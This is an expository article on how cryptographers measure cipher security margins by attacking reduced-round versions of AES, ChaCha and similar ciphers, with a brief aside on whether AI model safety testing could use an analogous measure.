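# Attacks on shortened ciphers as a measure of security margin, and whether AI safety can be measured the same way

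## Ciphers made of repeated rounds, and models made of stacked layers

A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with a secret number, the key, can unscramble it. Most modern ciphers repeat the same short sequence of operations on the data many times, and cryptographers call each repetition a round. Cryptanalysts, who look for weaknesses in ciphers, usually make no progress against a good cipher with all its rounds. They therefore attack versions with fewer rounds, and treat the difference between the number they can break and the number in the full cipher as a security margin. Green (2026), in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, calls this standard practice. AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard of 2001, has 10, 12 or 14 rounds depending on the length of its key. The attack that prompted Green's post, which the AI company Anthropic announced in July 2026, works against seven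 rounds.

Today's AI models also consist of many similar layers applied in sequence. Researchers can make a model shallower, smaller or less trained, or limit the computation it uses to answer, and test how safely the weakened version behaves. Whether such tests could measure a safety margin, as attacks on shortened ciphers measure a security margin, depends on how closely models resemble ciphers.

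### Keys, blocks and streams

AES and the other ciphers discussed here are symmetric, meaning that the sender and receiver use the same key. A key is a string of bits (zeros and ones). Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 2^128 possible 128-bit keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38.

A block cipher encrypts a message in pieces of fixed size. AES uses a key to turn 128 bits of readable message, the plaintext, into 128 bits of ciphertext. In *Systematic Review of Lightweight Cryptographic Algorithms*, Khan, Kozyri and Dagenborg (2023) treat block size and key size as the quantitative measures of a cipher's security, but these sizes only set an upper limit on it. A cipher with a very long key is still weak if its output shows a pattern that an attacker can use.

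A stream cipher produces a long run of random-looking bits, the keystream, and combines it with the message bit by bit. The main example here is ChaCha, which Bernstein's *The ChaCha family of stream ciphers* presents as a 2008 variant of his earlier cipher Salsa20. *ChaCha20 and Poly1305 for IETF Protocols* (Nir and Langley, 2018) describes a version for use on the internet. It takes a 256-bit key, a block counter and a nonce (a number that the sender must never use twice with the same key), and produces 64 bytes of keystream at a time. The receiver, who has the same key, generates the same keystream and uses it to recover the message.

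### Why designers repeat one cheap round

A single round is nearly always weak. *The Salsa20 family of stream ciphers* (Bernstein, 2007) points out that in Salsa20, which holds its data as 16 numbers, a change to one number sometimes cannot reach another until the third round. Repeating the round fixes this because each pass spreads every change further and mixes it with more of the key.

A designer could instead build one complicated function, or use several different kinds of round. Bernstein considered and rejected both, mainly because they would be slower or need more resources. Multiplication mixes numbers thoroughly but is slow on many processors. Large lookup tables also mix well, but on most platforms the time a lookup takes can leak information about the key. Varying the rounds might make attacks harder, but it needs more code, and he saw much better evidence in the literature for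 the security benefit of adding rounds than for that of varying them.

Extra rounds make a cipher slower. On one processor that Bernstein tested, Salsa20 needed 1.88 cycles per byte with 8 rounds, 2.80 with 12 and 3.93 with the full 20. Designers therefore have a reason to limit the number of rounds, and Khan and colleagues list cutting rounds among the usual ways to make a cipher light enough for small devices.

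### Addition, rotation and XOR

ChaCha belongs to a family called ARX ciphers, whose rounds use only modular addition, bit rotation and XOR. All three are easy to follow on four-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 15:

- Modular addition wraps around like a clock. 11 + 7 makes 18, which is 2 more than 16, so the answer is 2. In binary, 1011 + 0111 = 0010, once the final carry drops off the end.
- XOR, short for "exclusive or", compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. 1011 XOR 0111 = 1100.
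- Rotation moves every bit along and brings back at one end whatever falls off the other. Rotating 1100 left by one place gives 1001.

ChaCha applies these operations to 32-bit numbers, called words. Its basic unit, the quarter-round, works on four words, a, b, c and d. It adds b to a, XORs the new a into d, and rotates d by 16 places. Next it adds the new d to c, XORs the result into b, and rotates b by 12 places. It then repeats all these steps with rotations of 8 and 7 places. After these twelve fast operations, each of the four words depends on all four of the originals.

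The full state is a four-by-four grid of words. Eight hold the key, and the rest hold the nonce, the counter and constants. One round applies the quarter-round to each of the four columns, and the next applies it to four diagonals. ChaCha alternates between the two for 20 rounds, then adds the starting grid to the scrambled one. Every quarter-round is reversible, so without this addition anyone who saw the output could run the rounds backwards.

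Neither addition nor XOR provides security alone. If a cipher used only XOR and rotation, every output bit would be the XOR of some fixed set of message bits and key bits, however many rounds it had. An attacker could write these relations as linear equations and solve them for the key. A cipher that used only addition would have the same weakness, with equations in ordinary arithmetic.

Mixing addition and XOR spoils the algebra of both, because addition carries from one bit to the next. The numbers 0000 and 0001 differ in one bit, but adding 1 to each gives 0001 and 0010, which differ in two. The numbers 0010 and 0011 also differ only in the lowest bit, but adding 1 to each gives 0011 and 0100, which differ in three. With XOR in place of addition, the results would differ in one bit every time. How far a change spreads through an addition depends on the numbers being added, which the attacker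 cannot see. Aumasson (2026) writes in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* that each operation destroys linearity with respect to the other. The resulting cipher is a long sequence of elementary steps with no shorter description.

A long enough chain of these three operations can simulate any circuit, so Bernstein calls it a superstition to think they are too simple to be safe.

### What counts as an attack

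Trying every key, or brute force, works against any cipher of this kind if the attacker has enough time, so it serves as the baseline. Schneier's *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis* defines a break as any weakness that an attacker can exploit with less effort than brute force. By this definition, a method that takes 2^110 encryptions breaks a cipher with a 128-bit key, even though nobody could carry it out.

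Cryptanalysts express the work an attack requires as a power of two because the numbers are so large. Adding 10 to the exponent multiplies the work by about a thousand, and adding 20 multiplies it by about a million. In *Too Much Crypto*, Aumasson (2020) estimated that all the world's Bitcoin miners, at their combined speed at the time, would need about 2^38 years (roughly 275 billion) to perform 2^128 operations.

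Cryptographers measure an attack by the time, data and memory it requires. Time is the number of operations, often counted in encryptions. Data is the amount of plaintext and ciphertext the attacker must collect from the cipher under attack. Memory is the storage the method needs while it runs. Aumasson writes that the best attack as of January 2020 on seven rounds of AES with a 128-bit key needed 2^99 encryptions, 2^97 plaintexts chosen by the attacker and 2^100 bytes of storage. By his figures, all the hard drives shipped in 2016 could hold about 2^72 bytes.

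An attacker can often trade one resource for another. Against six rounds of ChaCha, Aumasson lists one version of an attack that needs 2^116 of both time and data, and another that needs only 2^37.5 of data but 2^127.5 of time. It isn't obvious which is better, so giving a single number for an attack's difficulty always means choosing how to weigh one resource against another. The estimates are also rough, because cryptanalysts tend to ignore that fetching something from a huge memory takes far longer than adding two numbers.

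Attacks also differ in their goal. Key recovery yields the key, and with it every message sent under that key. A distinguisher only tells the cipher's output apart from random data. Aumasson imagines an extreme distinguisher that makes 2^100 queries to a sealed box, guesses whether the box contains AES or something random, and is right 50.1% of the time. He writes that academic cryptographers would agree that AES was broken, yet no one could use the method to read a single message. Distinguishers generally reach more rounds than key recovery does. One covers 12 rounds of AES, two more than the version with a 128-bit key has, but it assumes the attacker already knows the key, and it has caused little alarm.

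Still, a distinguisher can often be extended into an attack that recovers the key. The 2007 attack on eight-round Salsa20, which Bernstein summarizes, used a slight bias that survives four rounds. The cryptanalysts covered the other four rounds by guessing 228 of the 256 key bits and working backwards from the output. This took 2^249 operations, which counts as an attack because trying every key would take 2^256.

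### How a pattern fades from round to round

The most important patterns here are differences. Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* introduced a method that tracks how the difference between two related plaintexts changes as the cipher encrypts both under the same key. It was the first published attack to break all 16 rounds of DES, the American standard that preceded AES, in fewer than 2^55 operations.

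Suppose an attacker flips the lowest bit of a number, and the cipher then adds another number that the attacker does not know. Half the time no carry follows, and the two results differ only in that bit. If a round contains four such additions, the chance that the difference gets through all of them without a carry is (1/2)⁴, or 1/16.

If a pattern survives each round independently with probability 1/16, or 2^-4, it survives r rounds with probability 2^(-4r). The attacker must therefore try about 2^(4r) pairs of messages to see it survive once. A real attack needs a few survivors, which only multiplies the total by a small constant.

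| Rounds | Chance of survival | Pairs of messages needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^-4 | 16 |
| 2 | 2^-8 | 256 |
| 4 | 2^-16 | 65,536 |
| 8 | 2^-32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 16 | 2^-64 | about 1.8 × 10^19 |
| 32 | 2^-128 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |

Each extra round means the attacker needs about sixteen times as many pairs, while the user has to compute only one more round. An attacker who can collect 2^40 pairs can break 10 rounds, and with a million times as much data could break 15. In a cipher with 128-bit blocks, the pattern is useless from 32 rounds on, because any particular output difference turns up by chance about once in 2^128 tries anyway.

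Real ciphers follow this arithmetic only roughly. Qin and Wu (2022), in *Towards non-independence of modular additions in searching differential trails of ARX ciphers*, explain that most automatic searches multiply probabilities this way, one addition at a time, because addition is the only nonlinear step in an ARX cipher. But when one addition feeds into the next and a difference has passed through the first, its outputs are no longer evenly distributed, which changes the probability at the second. *On additive differential probabilities of the composition of bitwise exclusive-or* (2023) contains the same warning for XOR followed by rotation.

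The error can make a pattern seem either more or less likely than it is. Some published patterns turned out to be impossible, because the two additions placed contradictory conditions on the same bits. Others are more likely than they seemed. For eight rounds of Chaskey, an ARX algorithm that checks whether a message is genuine, the designers' pattern has a probability of 2^-293 if the additions are independent. Qin and Wu put it at about 2^-285, more than 200 times higher. Both probabilities are too low to pose a practical threat, but the difference is equivalent to almost two rounds in the toy example.

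The work needed for an attack also does not rise by the same factor with each round. In Bernstein's figures for Salsa20, the best attack took 2^153 operations against seven rounds and 2^249 against eight. No known attack on nine or more rounds was appreciably better than brute force.

### Layers, safety training and attack success rate

Most large language models are transformers, which are neural networks built from a stack of layers, often several dozen. The model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Together these lists form a running state that passes through the layers in order. A layer typically has two parts. The first, called attention, brings in information from other tokens, and the second processes each token's list separately. Each part computes an adjustment and adds it to the running state, so earlier contributions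 remain unless a later layer cancels them. After the last layer, the model converts the state into a probability for every possible next token. In a standard transformer all the layers have the same form, but each has its own weights, which are numbers learned during training. Bernstein chose ChaCha's rotation distances himself, whereas no designer chooses the weights individually.

A model that has only learned to predict text will often continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one. Developers use further training, called safety training, to change this. They show the model examples of good answers and refusals, or they score its responses and adjust the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Testers then measure how well the model resists attacks, most often by the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts to get harmful output that a human or automated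 judge counts as successful. If 30 out of 200 harmful requests get a harmful answer, the rate is 15%. The rate depends on which requests the testers chose, how strict the judge was and how many tries each request got. If a method works on 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who makes a hundred attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

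## What a security margin is and how it is calculated

Calculating a security margin takes two numbers: the rounds in the cipher's specification, R, and the most rounds that any published attack reaches, r. For AES-128 (AES with a 128-bit key), R is 10 and r is 7. Cryptographers combine these two numbers in several ways:

- The rounds left over are R − r, which gives AES-128 a margin of 3. Aumasson defines the margin this way.
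- The share left over is (R − r)/R. Three rounds out of ten is 30%.
- The ratio R/r is sometimes called the safety factor. For AES-128 it is 10/7, or about 1.43. A ratio of 1 means that an attack reaches every round, and a ratio of 2 means that attacks reach half of them.

The share and the ratio always rank ciphers in the same order, because both depend only on the fraction r/R. Counting leftover rounds can give a different order. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of how well AI models attack ciphers, lists the record attacks on several ciphers. The record is 23 of 32 rounds for Simon-32/64, which leaves 9, and 14 of 22 for Speck-32/64, which leaves 8. Simon has more rounds left, but they are a smaller share of its total, 28% against 36%.

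The margin can also be stated as the number of operations an attack needs. If the best attack on a shortened cipher takes 2^t operations, that version offers t bits of security. Seven-round AES-128 offers about 99 bits, which is 29 fewer than its key length. Unlike a count of rounds, the number of operations shows whether an attack is nearly feasible or hopeless. But it describes only the shortened version, so it is different for each number of rounds.

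### Biham's minimal secure rounds

People began to dispute security margins during the contest that produced AES. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran the contest, accepted 15 candidates in 1998. Some designers had favored speed and others caution, so a simple speed test penalized the cautious ones.

Dworkin (1999), in *Second Advanced Encryption Standard Candidate Conference*, describes how Eli Biham proposed to correct for this. Biham estimated, for each candidate, the smallest number of rounds at which no attack would beat brute force. He then added two rounds and compared the speeds of the resulting versions. Twofish was fastest, followed by Serpent, MARS, Rijndael and CRYPTON. Serpent, which Biham had helped design, gained from the change because it had 32 rounds and its designers believed 16 were secure.

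The audience objected that two extra rounds might protect one cipher much more than another. Biham acknowledged the problem and pointed out that nobody can add a fraction of a round. Someone else asked about his estimate that an attack reached 32 rounds of the cipher CAST-256. He thought the designers' paper had suggested something like this, but said he could be mistaken. He knew of attacks on more than 20 rounds, which he had not published.

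Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (1999), in *Status Report on the First Round*, NIST's account of the first stage, made a similar complaint: Biham's figures mixed educated guesses with concrete results. They calculated margins from his minimum and again from a raw count of the rounds attacked, without the two extra. They also divided by the minimum instead of the total, so a cipher with 12 rounds that needs 10 has a margin of 20%. In the notation used here that is (R − r)/r, or the ratio minus one. For the five ciphers that became finalists, the two methods gave these results:

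| Cipher | Rounds specified | Biham's minimum | Margin | Raw count | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 32 | 20 | 60% | 12 | 166% |
| RC6 | 20 | 21 | −5% | 16 | 25% |
| Rijndael | 10 | 8 | 25% | 6 | 66% |
| Serpent | 32 | 17 | 88% | 15 | 113% |
| Twofish | 16 | 14 | 14% | 6 | 166% |

Twofish moves from fourth place to joint first, and Serpent from first to third. The raw counts were not all based on real attacks, since many restated Biham's figures. Serpent's 15 looks like his 17 without the two added rounds. A year later, the best published attack on Serpent reached only 9 rounds.

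NIST rejected Biham's speed comparison because it timed hypothetical ciphers instead of the submitted ones. Schneier and Whiting (2000) still repeated the comparison in *A Performance Comparison of the Five AES Finalists*, this time using the largest number of rounds that cryptanalysts had attacked.

### How NIST judged the five finalists

*The Twofish Team's Final Comments on AES Selection* (Schneier, Kelsey and colleagues, May 2000) proposed R/r as the best available measure and calculated it for every finalist. The team counted any attack that could detect a non-random property faster than a search through all the keys. They ignored unproven claims and attacks on versions with altered rounds, because removing an important component makes any cipher easy to break. They called their definition fairly arbitrary and admitted that it favors ciphers that few people have tried to attack. Their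 own cipher was one of the finalists and ranked second by this measure.

NIST published its decision that October in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2000). The NIST team wrote that a version with fewer rounds is really a different algorithm, so an attack on it does not necessarily imply anything about the original. A cipher could be secure with n rounds and vulnerable with n − 1. But they also noted that cryptanalysts routinely build on attacks against shortened versions, and that attacks never get worse over time, so they thought it prudent to estimate a margin. One possible measure, based on Biham's proposal, was how far the full number of rounds exceeds the largest number attacked. They expected this measure to be of some use, but warned against relying heavily on any single figure.

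NIST wanted to know how likely it was that someone would find a shortcut against a full cipher in the next several decades. Attacks on shortened versions offer some evidence because enough rounds can defeat the best-known methods, including differential cryptanalysis. But extrapolating from these attacks to the full cipher is difficult. Most of them needed so much data and memory that they were arguably harder to carry out than brute force.

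The measured margin also depends on how much attention a cipher has received. A simple design, or one with a well-studied ancestor, tends to attract more attacks and therefore have a smaller measured margin. A novel design can look safer only because cryptanalysts have had less time to work on it. Aumasson later argued that attacks on shortened versions are mostly good news for designers, because they show that experts worked on the cipher and still failed to break the full version. In his view, the worst case is a cipher with no published attacks.

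Even counting the rounds was difficult. MARS has 16 core rounds, which use the key, surrounded by 16 mixing rounds that do not. Attacks reached 11 of the 16 core rounds alone, 21 of all 32 rounds, or 7 of 18 if the mixing rounds count as only two. The share of rounds left over is therefore 31%, 34% or 61%. Rounds also differ between ciphers. MARS, RC6 and Twofish need two rounds to alter as much of the data as Rijndael or Serpent alters in one.

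Nechvatal and colleagues therefore used no formula. They listed the raw counts and described each margin in a word:

| Finalist | Rounds attacked, by NIST's count | NIST's description | Twofish team's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 11 of 16 core rounds, or 21 of 32 in total | High | 1.90 |
| RC6 | 12, 14 or 15 of 20, depending on key size | Adequate | 1.18 |
| Rijndael, 128-bit key | 6 or 7 of 10 | Adequate | 1.11 |
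| Rijndael, 192-bit key | 7 of 12 | Adequate | 1.33 |
| Rijndael, 256-bit key | 7, 8 or 9 of 14 | Adequate | 1.56 |
| Serpent | 6, 8 or 9 of 32, depending on key size | High | 3.56 |
| Twofish | 6 of 16 | High | 2.67 |

NIST's descriptions of the margins don't follow from the round counts. MARS has 31% of its rounds left if only the core rounds are counted, and Rijndael with a 128-bit key has 30%, yet NIST called MARS's margin high and Rijndael's adequate. NIST chose Rijndael, which became AES, even though critics had said its margin was on the low side. Rijndael was consistently among the fastest finalists, and NIST's team weighed security together with speed and other properties. The team acknowledged that judging the security of any unbroken cipher is largely guesswork.

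### Which attacks count

The two sets of figures for Rijndael differ because they are based on different attacks. NIST counted attacks on 7 of 10 rounds with a 128-bit key, a ratio of 1.43. The Twofish team's 1.11 comes from a nine-round attack on the 256-bit-key version. The team had too little data to treat each key size separately, so it used the largest number of rounds attacked for all three key sizes.

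That nine-round attack is a related-key attack, in which the attacker obtains messages encrypted under several unknown keys and chooses how those keys differ. Few real systems allow this, but designers still try to make ciphers resist such attacks because people use ciphers in unexpected ways.

AES-128 has no security margin under the strict definition of a break, which counts any saving over brute force. Aumasson cites an attack on all ten rounds that takes about 2^126.2 operations, roughly a quarter of the 2^128 that brute force needs. The attack also needs 2^88 pairs of plaintext and ciphertext, and he thinks it would take more resources in practice than brute force. Other cryptanalysts have extended the technique to every cipher built from repeated rounds, so none of these ciphers would have a margin under the strict definition. Fluri and colleagues give seven rounds as the record for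 attacks on AES.

The alternative is to count only attacks that someone could carry out. Biryukov, Dunkelman and colleagues (2010), in *Key Recovery Attacks of Practical Complexity on AES-256 Variants*, put the limit at around 2^64 basic instructions, or about 2^56 AES encryptions. They said one could estimate the margin by comparing this limit with the complexity of the best attack on the full cipher, or by comparing the number of rounds an attacker can break within the limit with the total number of rounds. They preferred the second method because practical attacks tend to advance slowly from round to round. If an attacker could break all but one round in practice, they wrote, the full cipher would be "one idea away from disaster", even if no attack on it was faster than brute force.

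For AES-256, the version with 14 rounds and a 256-bit key, their figures give three very different margins:

| Attacks counted | Rounds reached | Cost | Share left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cheaper than brute force, with related keys | 14 of 14 | 2^99.5 | 0% |
| Practical only, with related keys | 10 of 14 | 2^45 | 29% |
| Practical only, with a single key | 6 of 14 | 2^44 | 57% |

A margin therefore means little unless its author says which attacks it covers.

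Aumasson's answer to this problem is to grade a cipher by the seriousness of the best attack on it. He uses four grades:

- *Analyzed* means that an attack exploits the cipher's structure but is less efficient than brute force. His example is an attack on a 128-bit key that takes 2^100 time and 2^80 memory.
- *Attacked* means that an attack beats brute force on paper but remains impossible in practice, such as one that takes 2^220 operations against a 256-bit key.
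- *Wounded* means that further improvements could make the attack practical. His example is a key recovery in 2^100 operations.
- *Broken* means that someone could carry out the attack now or in the near future, for example in 2^80 operations.

Only the last two call for any response: a wounded cipher may need replacing, depending on its use, and a broken one certainly does.

Although 2^100 is far less than 2^128, Aumasson justifies the first grade by noting that memory also costs money. Someone who could afford 2^80 units of storage might instead buy processors and search for the key in parallel. If a unit of storage cost as much as a processor, the same money would buy 2^80 processors, each of which would need to try only 2^48 of the 2^128 keys. Aumasson acknowledges that storage is cheaper than processors, so this is only a rough comparison.

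By these examples, AES-128 would be graded "broken" at five or six rounds but only "analyzed" at seven, where the attack needs about as much memory as time. Aumasson accepts that his grades are inaccurate for ciphers designed for 80-bit security or less. Speck-32/64, for example, has a 64-bit key, so brute force alone would put it in the "broken" category even if its rounds had no weakness.

### How large a margin designers aim for

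In *Another New AES Attack* (July 2009), Schneier responded to the practical attacks on AES-256 with a rule of thumb: if you can break n rounds of a cipher, design it with 2n or 3n. This leaves between half and two-thirds of the rounds unbroken. He suggested increasing AES-128 from 10 rounds to 16, AES-192 from 12 to 20, and AES-256 from 14 to 28. Sixteen rounds is about 2.3 times the seven that attacks on AES-128 reach. Since encryption time is roughly proportional to the number of rounds, AES-128 would take about 60% longer and AES-256 about twice as long. Schneier repeated the advice in *New Attack on AES* (2011) when another attack appeared.

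Others had proposed similar targets during the AES contest. Lars Knudsen, another of Serpent's designers, recommended a ratio of at least 2. Adi Shamir suggested a couple of rounds above the secure minimum for 128-bit keys, and twice the minimum for 256-bit keys. Schneier and colleagues supported Knudsen's target because a break ten years later would also expose data encrypted earlier. They calculated that Rijndael would need 18 rounds to reach a ratio of 2, and 24 to match Twofish's ratio.

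NIST left the number of rounds unchanged. Commenters disagreed about which ciphers needed more rounds and how many. It was unclear how to generate key material for the extra rounds in some ciphers, and much of the speed testing would have needed repeating. Rijndael's designers also maintained that their margin was sufficient.

None of these targets comes from a theory of how many rounds are enough. Aumasson writes that the number of rounds reflects the designers' tolerance for risk and confidence in the design. Designers who enter a contest also have a strong reason to be cautious, since an early break could eliminate their cipher. Aumasson considers Schneier's rule too conservative and has proposed fewer rounds for several ciphers, including AES and ChaCha.

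### Record attacks as of July 2026

Fluri and colleagues give the number of rounds and the cost for the best attacks on seven widely studied ciphers. These are attacks that beat brute force but are too expensive to run. The margins below follow from their figures:

| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Rounds left | Share left | Ratio | Time for the attack | Brute force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaCha | 7 of 20 | 13 | 65% | 2.86 | 2^148.2 | 2^256 |
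| Katan-32 | 124 of 254 | 130 | 51% | 2.05 | 2^76 | 2^80 |
| Skinny-64/64 | 17 of 32 | 15 | 47% | 1.88 | 2^61.8 | 2^64 |
| Speck-32/64 | 14 of 22 | 8 | 36% | 1.57 | 2^60.6 | 2^64 |
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 | 3 | 30% | 1.43 | 2^99 | 2^128 |
| Simon-32/64 | 23 of 32 | 9 | 28% | 1.39 | 2^61.8 | 2^64 |
| Present-80 | 29 of 31 | 2 | 6% | 1.07 | 2^78.9 | 2^80 |

An attack that needs more resources reaches 7.5 rounds of ChaCha. Counting it would lower the share of rounds left unbroken to about 63% and the ratio of total rounds to broken rounds to 2.67. Anthropic's seven-round attack on AES doesn't change the number of rounds counted as broken for that cipher.

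Only ChaCha and Katan-32 meet the lower end of Schneier's rule. Katan-32 also shows why spare rounds are a poor basis for comparing ciphers. It has 130 spare rounds and AES-128 has three, but each Katan-32 round computes just two new bits, so having 43 times as many spare rounds does not make it 43 times safer.

The 29-round attack on Present-80 leaves a margin of only two rounds, but it is barely faster than brute force, saving a factor of about 2.2. It also needs 2^63.93 blocks of data. Present-80 encrypts 64 bits at a time, so only 2^64 different blocks exist, and the attacker would have to collect about 95% of them. With that collection, an attacker could decrypt nearly any message under the same key by looking up its blocks, without finding the key. AES-128 has a larger margin, even though the seven-round attack on it saves a factor of 2^29, or more than 500 million.

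### How much one more round costs the attacker

In the toy cipher described earlier, every extra round multiplied the attacker's work by 16, so each added four bits of security. AES behaves very differently. Fluri and colleagues put the best attacks on five, six and seven rounds at about 2^16, 2^40 and 2^99 operations:

| Rounds of AES-128 | Cost of the best attack | Increase over the previous round |
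|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2^16 | – |
| 6 | 2^40 | 24 bits, or about 17 million times |
| 7 | 2^99 | 59 bits, or about 6 × 10^17 times |

The five-round attack takes about 65,000 operations, and the six-round attack is well within the practical limit that Biryukov and colleagues set. The seven-round attack is far from practical. Fluri and colleagues call this a threshold effect, in which a cipher that looks strong at one setting can become trivial to break when weakened slightly.

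The jump makes extrapolation unreliable. A cryptanalyst who knew only the work needed to attack five and six rounds, and assumed equal steps, would predict 2^64 for seven. The actual figure is 2^35 (about 34 billion) times higher. Adding another 59 bits would put eight rounds at 2^158, well above brute force.

These three figures come from different attacks, which need different amounts of data and memory. Aumasson cites another seven-round attack that needs only 2^30 plaintexts, about a billion, instead of 2^97, but it takes more than 2^146 operations. That is more than brute force needs against a 128-bit key, so the attack counts only against the AES versions with longer keys. An attacker who can collect only about a billion plaintexts can't break seven rounds of AES-128 with either of these attacks.

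## How the margins of ChaCha and AES have held up

A security margin is partly a forecast. Someone who trusts ChaCha because attacks cover only about seven of its 20 rounds expects that cryptanalysts won't break all 20 while the encrypted data still matters. ChaCha and AES are old enough that we can compare such forecasts with what happened.

### ChaCha since 2008

The first attack on seven-round ChaCha appeared in 2008, the same year as the cipher, and took about 2^248 operations. Cryptanalysts reduced that number only slightly over the next ten years. In *crypto*, a message to the Linux kernel's mailing list, Biggers (2018) quotes the cryptographer Samuel Neves, who put it at 2^235 by then. Neves wrote that every attack so far appeared to "hit a wall at 8 rounds". He thought 12 rounds seemed to offer a reasonable margin, somewhat better than that of AES. He was right if the margin is measured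 as the share of rounds beyond the best attack, which would be 42% for 12-round ChaCha and is 30% for AES-128.

Progress then sped up. The table below gives the number of operations for selected attacks. The figures up to 2022 come from *Improved Differential-Linear Attacks*, those for 2024 and 2025 from *Improved Cryptanalysis of ChaCha* (Flórez-Gutiérrez and Todo, 2025), and those for 2026 from *Enhanced Differential-Linear Cryptanalysis of ChaCha Based on Bit Puncturing* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026).

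| Year | Six rounds | Seven rounds | More than seven rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2^139 | 2^248 | – |
| 2016 | 2^116 | 2^237.7 | – |
| 2022 | 2^77.4 | 2^230.9 | 2^255.6 (7.25 rounds) |
| 2024 | 2^71.0 | 2^189.7 | 2^255.2 (7.5 rounds) |
| 2025 | 2^57.4 | 2^148.2 | 2^250.2 (7.5 rounds) |
| 2026 | – | 2^142.1 | 2^242.0 (7.5 rounds) |

The work needed for the seven-round attack fell by 17 bits between 2008 and 2022, and by another 89 bits in the next four years, partly because the method changed. Since 2008, attackers had used experiments to find which key bits they could ignore without spoiling their calculation. Flórez-Gutiérrez and Todo instead worked out the best approximation from theory, which earlier theoretical work had failed to do. Their fastest attack needs far more data than the 2024 attack. With about the same amount of data, theirs takes 2^154.2 operations, which is still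 35 bits less than the 2024 attack.

Attacks on ChaCha reached seven rounds in 2008 and reach 7.5 today, so the share of rounds left unbroken has fallen only from 65% to 62.5%. Aumasson found no published attack on eight rounds when he reviewed the field in November 2025, and the September 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues stops at 7.5. For Salsa20, ChaCha's older relative, *Divide-and-Conquer Trail Enumeration Puncturing* (2025) presents the first attack on eight rounds with a 128-bit key, which was the first increase in the number of rounds attacked since 2008.

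The margin is therefore almost the same as it was 18 years ago when counted in rounds, but it has shrunk by more than 100 bits when measured by attack time. Going from 7 to 7.5 rounds currently raises the attack time by 100 bits, from 2^142 to 2^242. The 7.5-round attack is only 14 bits faster than trying all 2^256 keys. Unless the next half-round adds far less time, an eight-round attack needs another large improvement to be faster than trying every key.

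The loss of bits would have mattered to anyone who had chosen a shorter version because of the old figures. In 2016, six rounds of ChaCha seemed to offer 116 bits of security. Nine years later the figure was 57 bits, and *6 years after too much crypto* (Aumasson, 2025) calls that amount of computation practical. The attacker would still need about 2^55 outputs, or two exbibytes of data, and control over the nonces. Aumasson says that is more data than all the large cloud companies store together. But his earlier estimate of the total capacity of hard drives shipped in 2016 is about 2,000 times larger than two exbibytes, so storage can't be the main obstacle. It would be harder to make a target produce that much output under one key, with nonces that the attacker picks.

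Breaking seven rounds of ChaCha is still far from practical. By Aumasson's count, the 2025 attack needs about 2^126 blocks of output. The cipher's nonce and counter total 128 bits, so a single key can produce at most 2^128 blocks, and the attacker would have to collect a quarter of them.

### AES since 1998

AES has a longer record than ChaCha, and attacks on it have advanced less often. When Rijndael's designers submitted it in 1998, they described an attack on six rounds that took 2^72 operations. Two years later, other cryptanalysts had reduced this to 2^44, and it is now about 2^40. The 2^99 attack on seven rounds with a 128-bit key dates from 2013, and nobody improved on its time for 13 years. Aumasson writes that practical attacks still reach only six rounds.

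He also mentions a 2025 proof that eight-round AES is close to ideal in how differences between inputs turn into differences between outputs. A proof like this is stronger evidence than another failed attack, because it doesn't depend on how hard anyone tried. However, it covers only this property, and an attacker may use others.

When NIST announced its choice in October 2000, Schneier, as quoted by Aumasson, believed that someone would find an academic attack on Rijndael within five years, but that nobody would ever find one that let them read its traffic. The attacks on all the rounds of AES came later than he predicted, in 2009 and 2011, and they either save work only in theory or require related keys. His second prediction has held so far.

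### The case for fewer rounds

If margins hold up this well, designers may have made them larger than necessary. Aumasson argued this in *Too Much Crypto*, first posted in 2019 and revised in July 2026. He starts from the claim that every sound design is secure after some number of rounds, unless it has a flaw that doesn't depend on the number of rounds, and that further rounds only add running time. Designers have to find a sensible number between ten thousand rounds, which would surely be enough but far too slow, and one round more than attackers can break in practice, which might be too few.

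Aumasson accepts that designers have to be cautious during a contest, but objects that nobody reduces the number of rounds later, when years of research have shown how many are unnecessary. He suggests that the people with the expertise to argue for fewer rounds have little reason to care about speed, while those who do care lack that expertise. The worst case he gives is SHA-3, an American standard for hash functions, which compress a file of any length into a short fingerprint. The best practical attack on SHA-3 breaks five rounds, but it has 24, because its designers raised the number from 18 after someone published an attack on 18 rounds that needed 2^1024 operations.

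Aumasson adds that cryptanalysts who fail to break a cipher have little to publish, but when the number of rounds is adjustable, they can report breaking a version with one more round than before. Such results accumulate even when the cipher is in no danger, which is partly why he counts them as failures to break the full version.

Aumasson also argues that an attack needing 2^200 operations is as impossible as one needing 2^256, so the difference doesn't affect anyone's safety. He adds that the devices running the cipher nearly always have software flaws that are much easier to exploit. He compares the situation to bridges in *Too Much Crypto explained*, a summary that he had an AI model draft and then edited heavily. Engineers give every bridge a safety margin, but they don't design highway bridges to carry a fleet of aircraft carriers.

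One of his illustrations in the 2020 version is wrong, though. He imagines an attack on AES-128 that takes 2^100 operations, run on 10 billion processor cores that each test 10 billion keys a second, and says that even a one-in-a-million chance of success would take more than 12,000 years. The correct figure is about 12,000 seconds, or a little over three hours, and the whole attack would take about 400 years. Nobody owns such a machine, but 2^100 operations is closer to feasible than his example suggests.

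Aumasson proposed these changes for AES and ChaCha, aiming for ciphers that no attack would ever bring near to a practical break:

| Cipher | Rounds now | Rounds proposed | Speed-up | Share left now | Share left if shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 10 | 9 | 1.1× | 30% | 22% |
| ChaCha | 20 | 8 | 2.5× | 65% | 12.5% |

The shares of rounds left are based on attacks that reach seven rounds of each cipher. If the 7.5-round attack on ChaCha counts, the eight-round version has only half a round left, or about 6% of its rounds.

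### Whether attacks always get better

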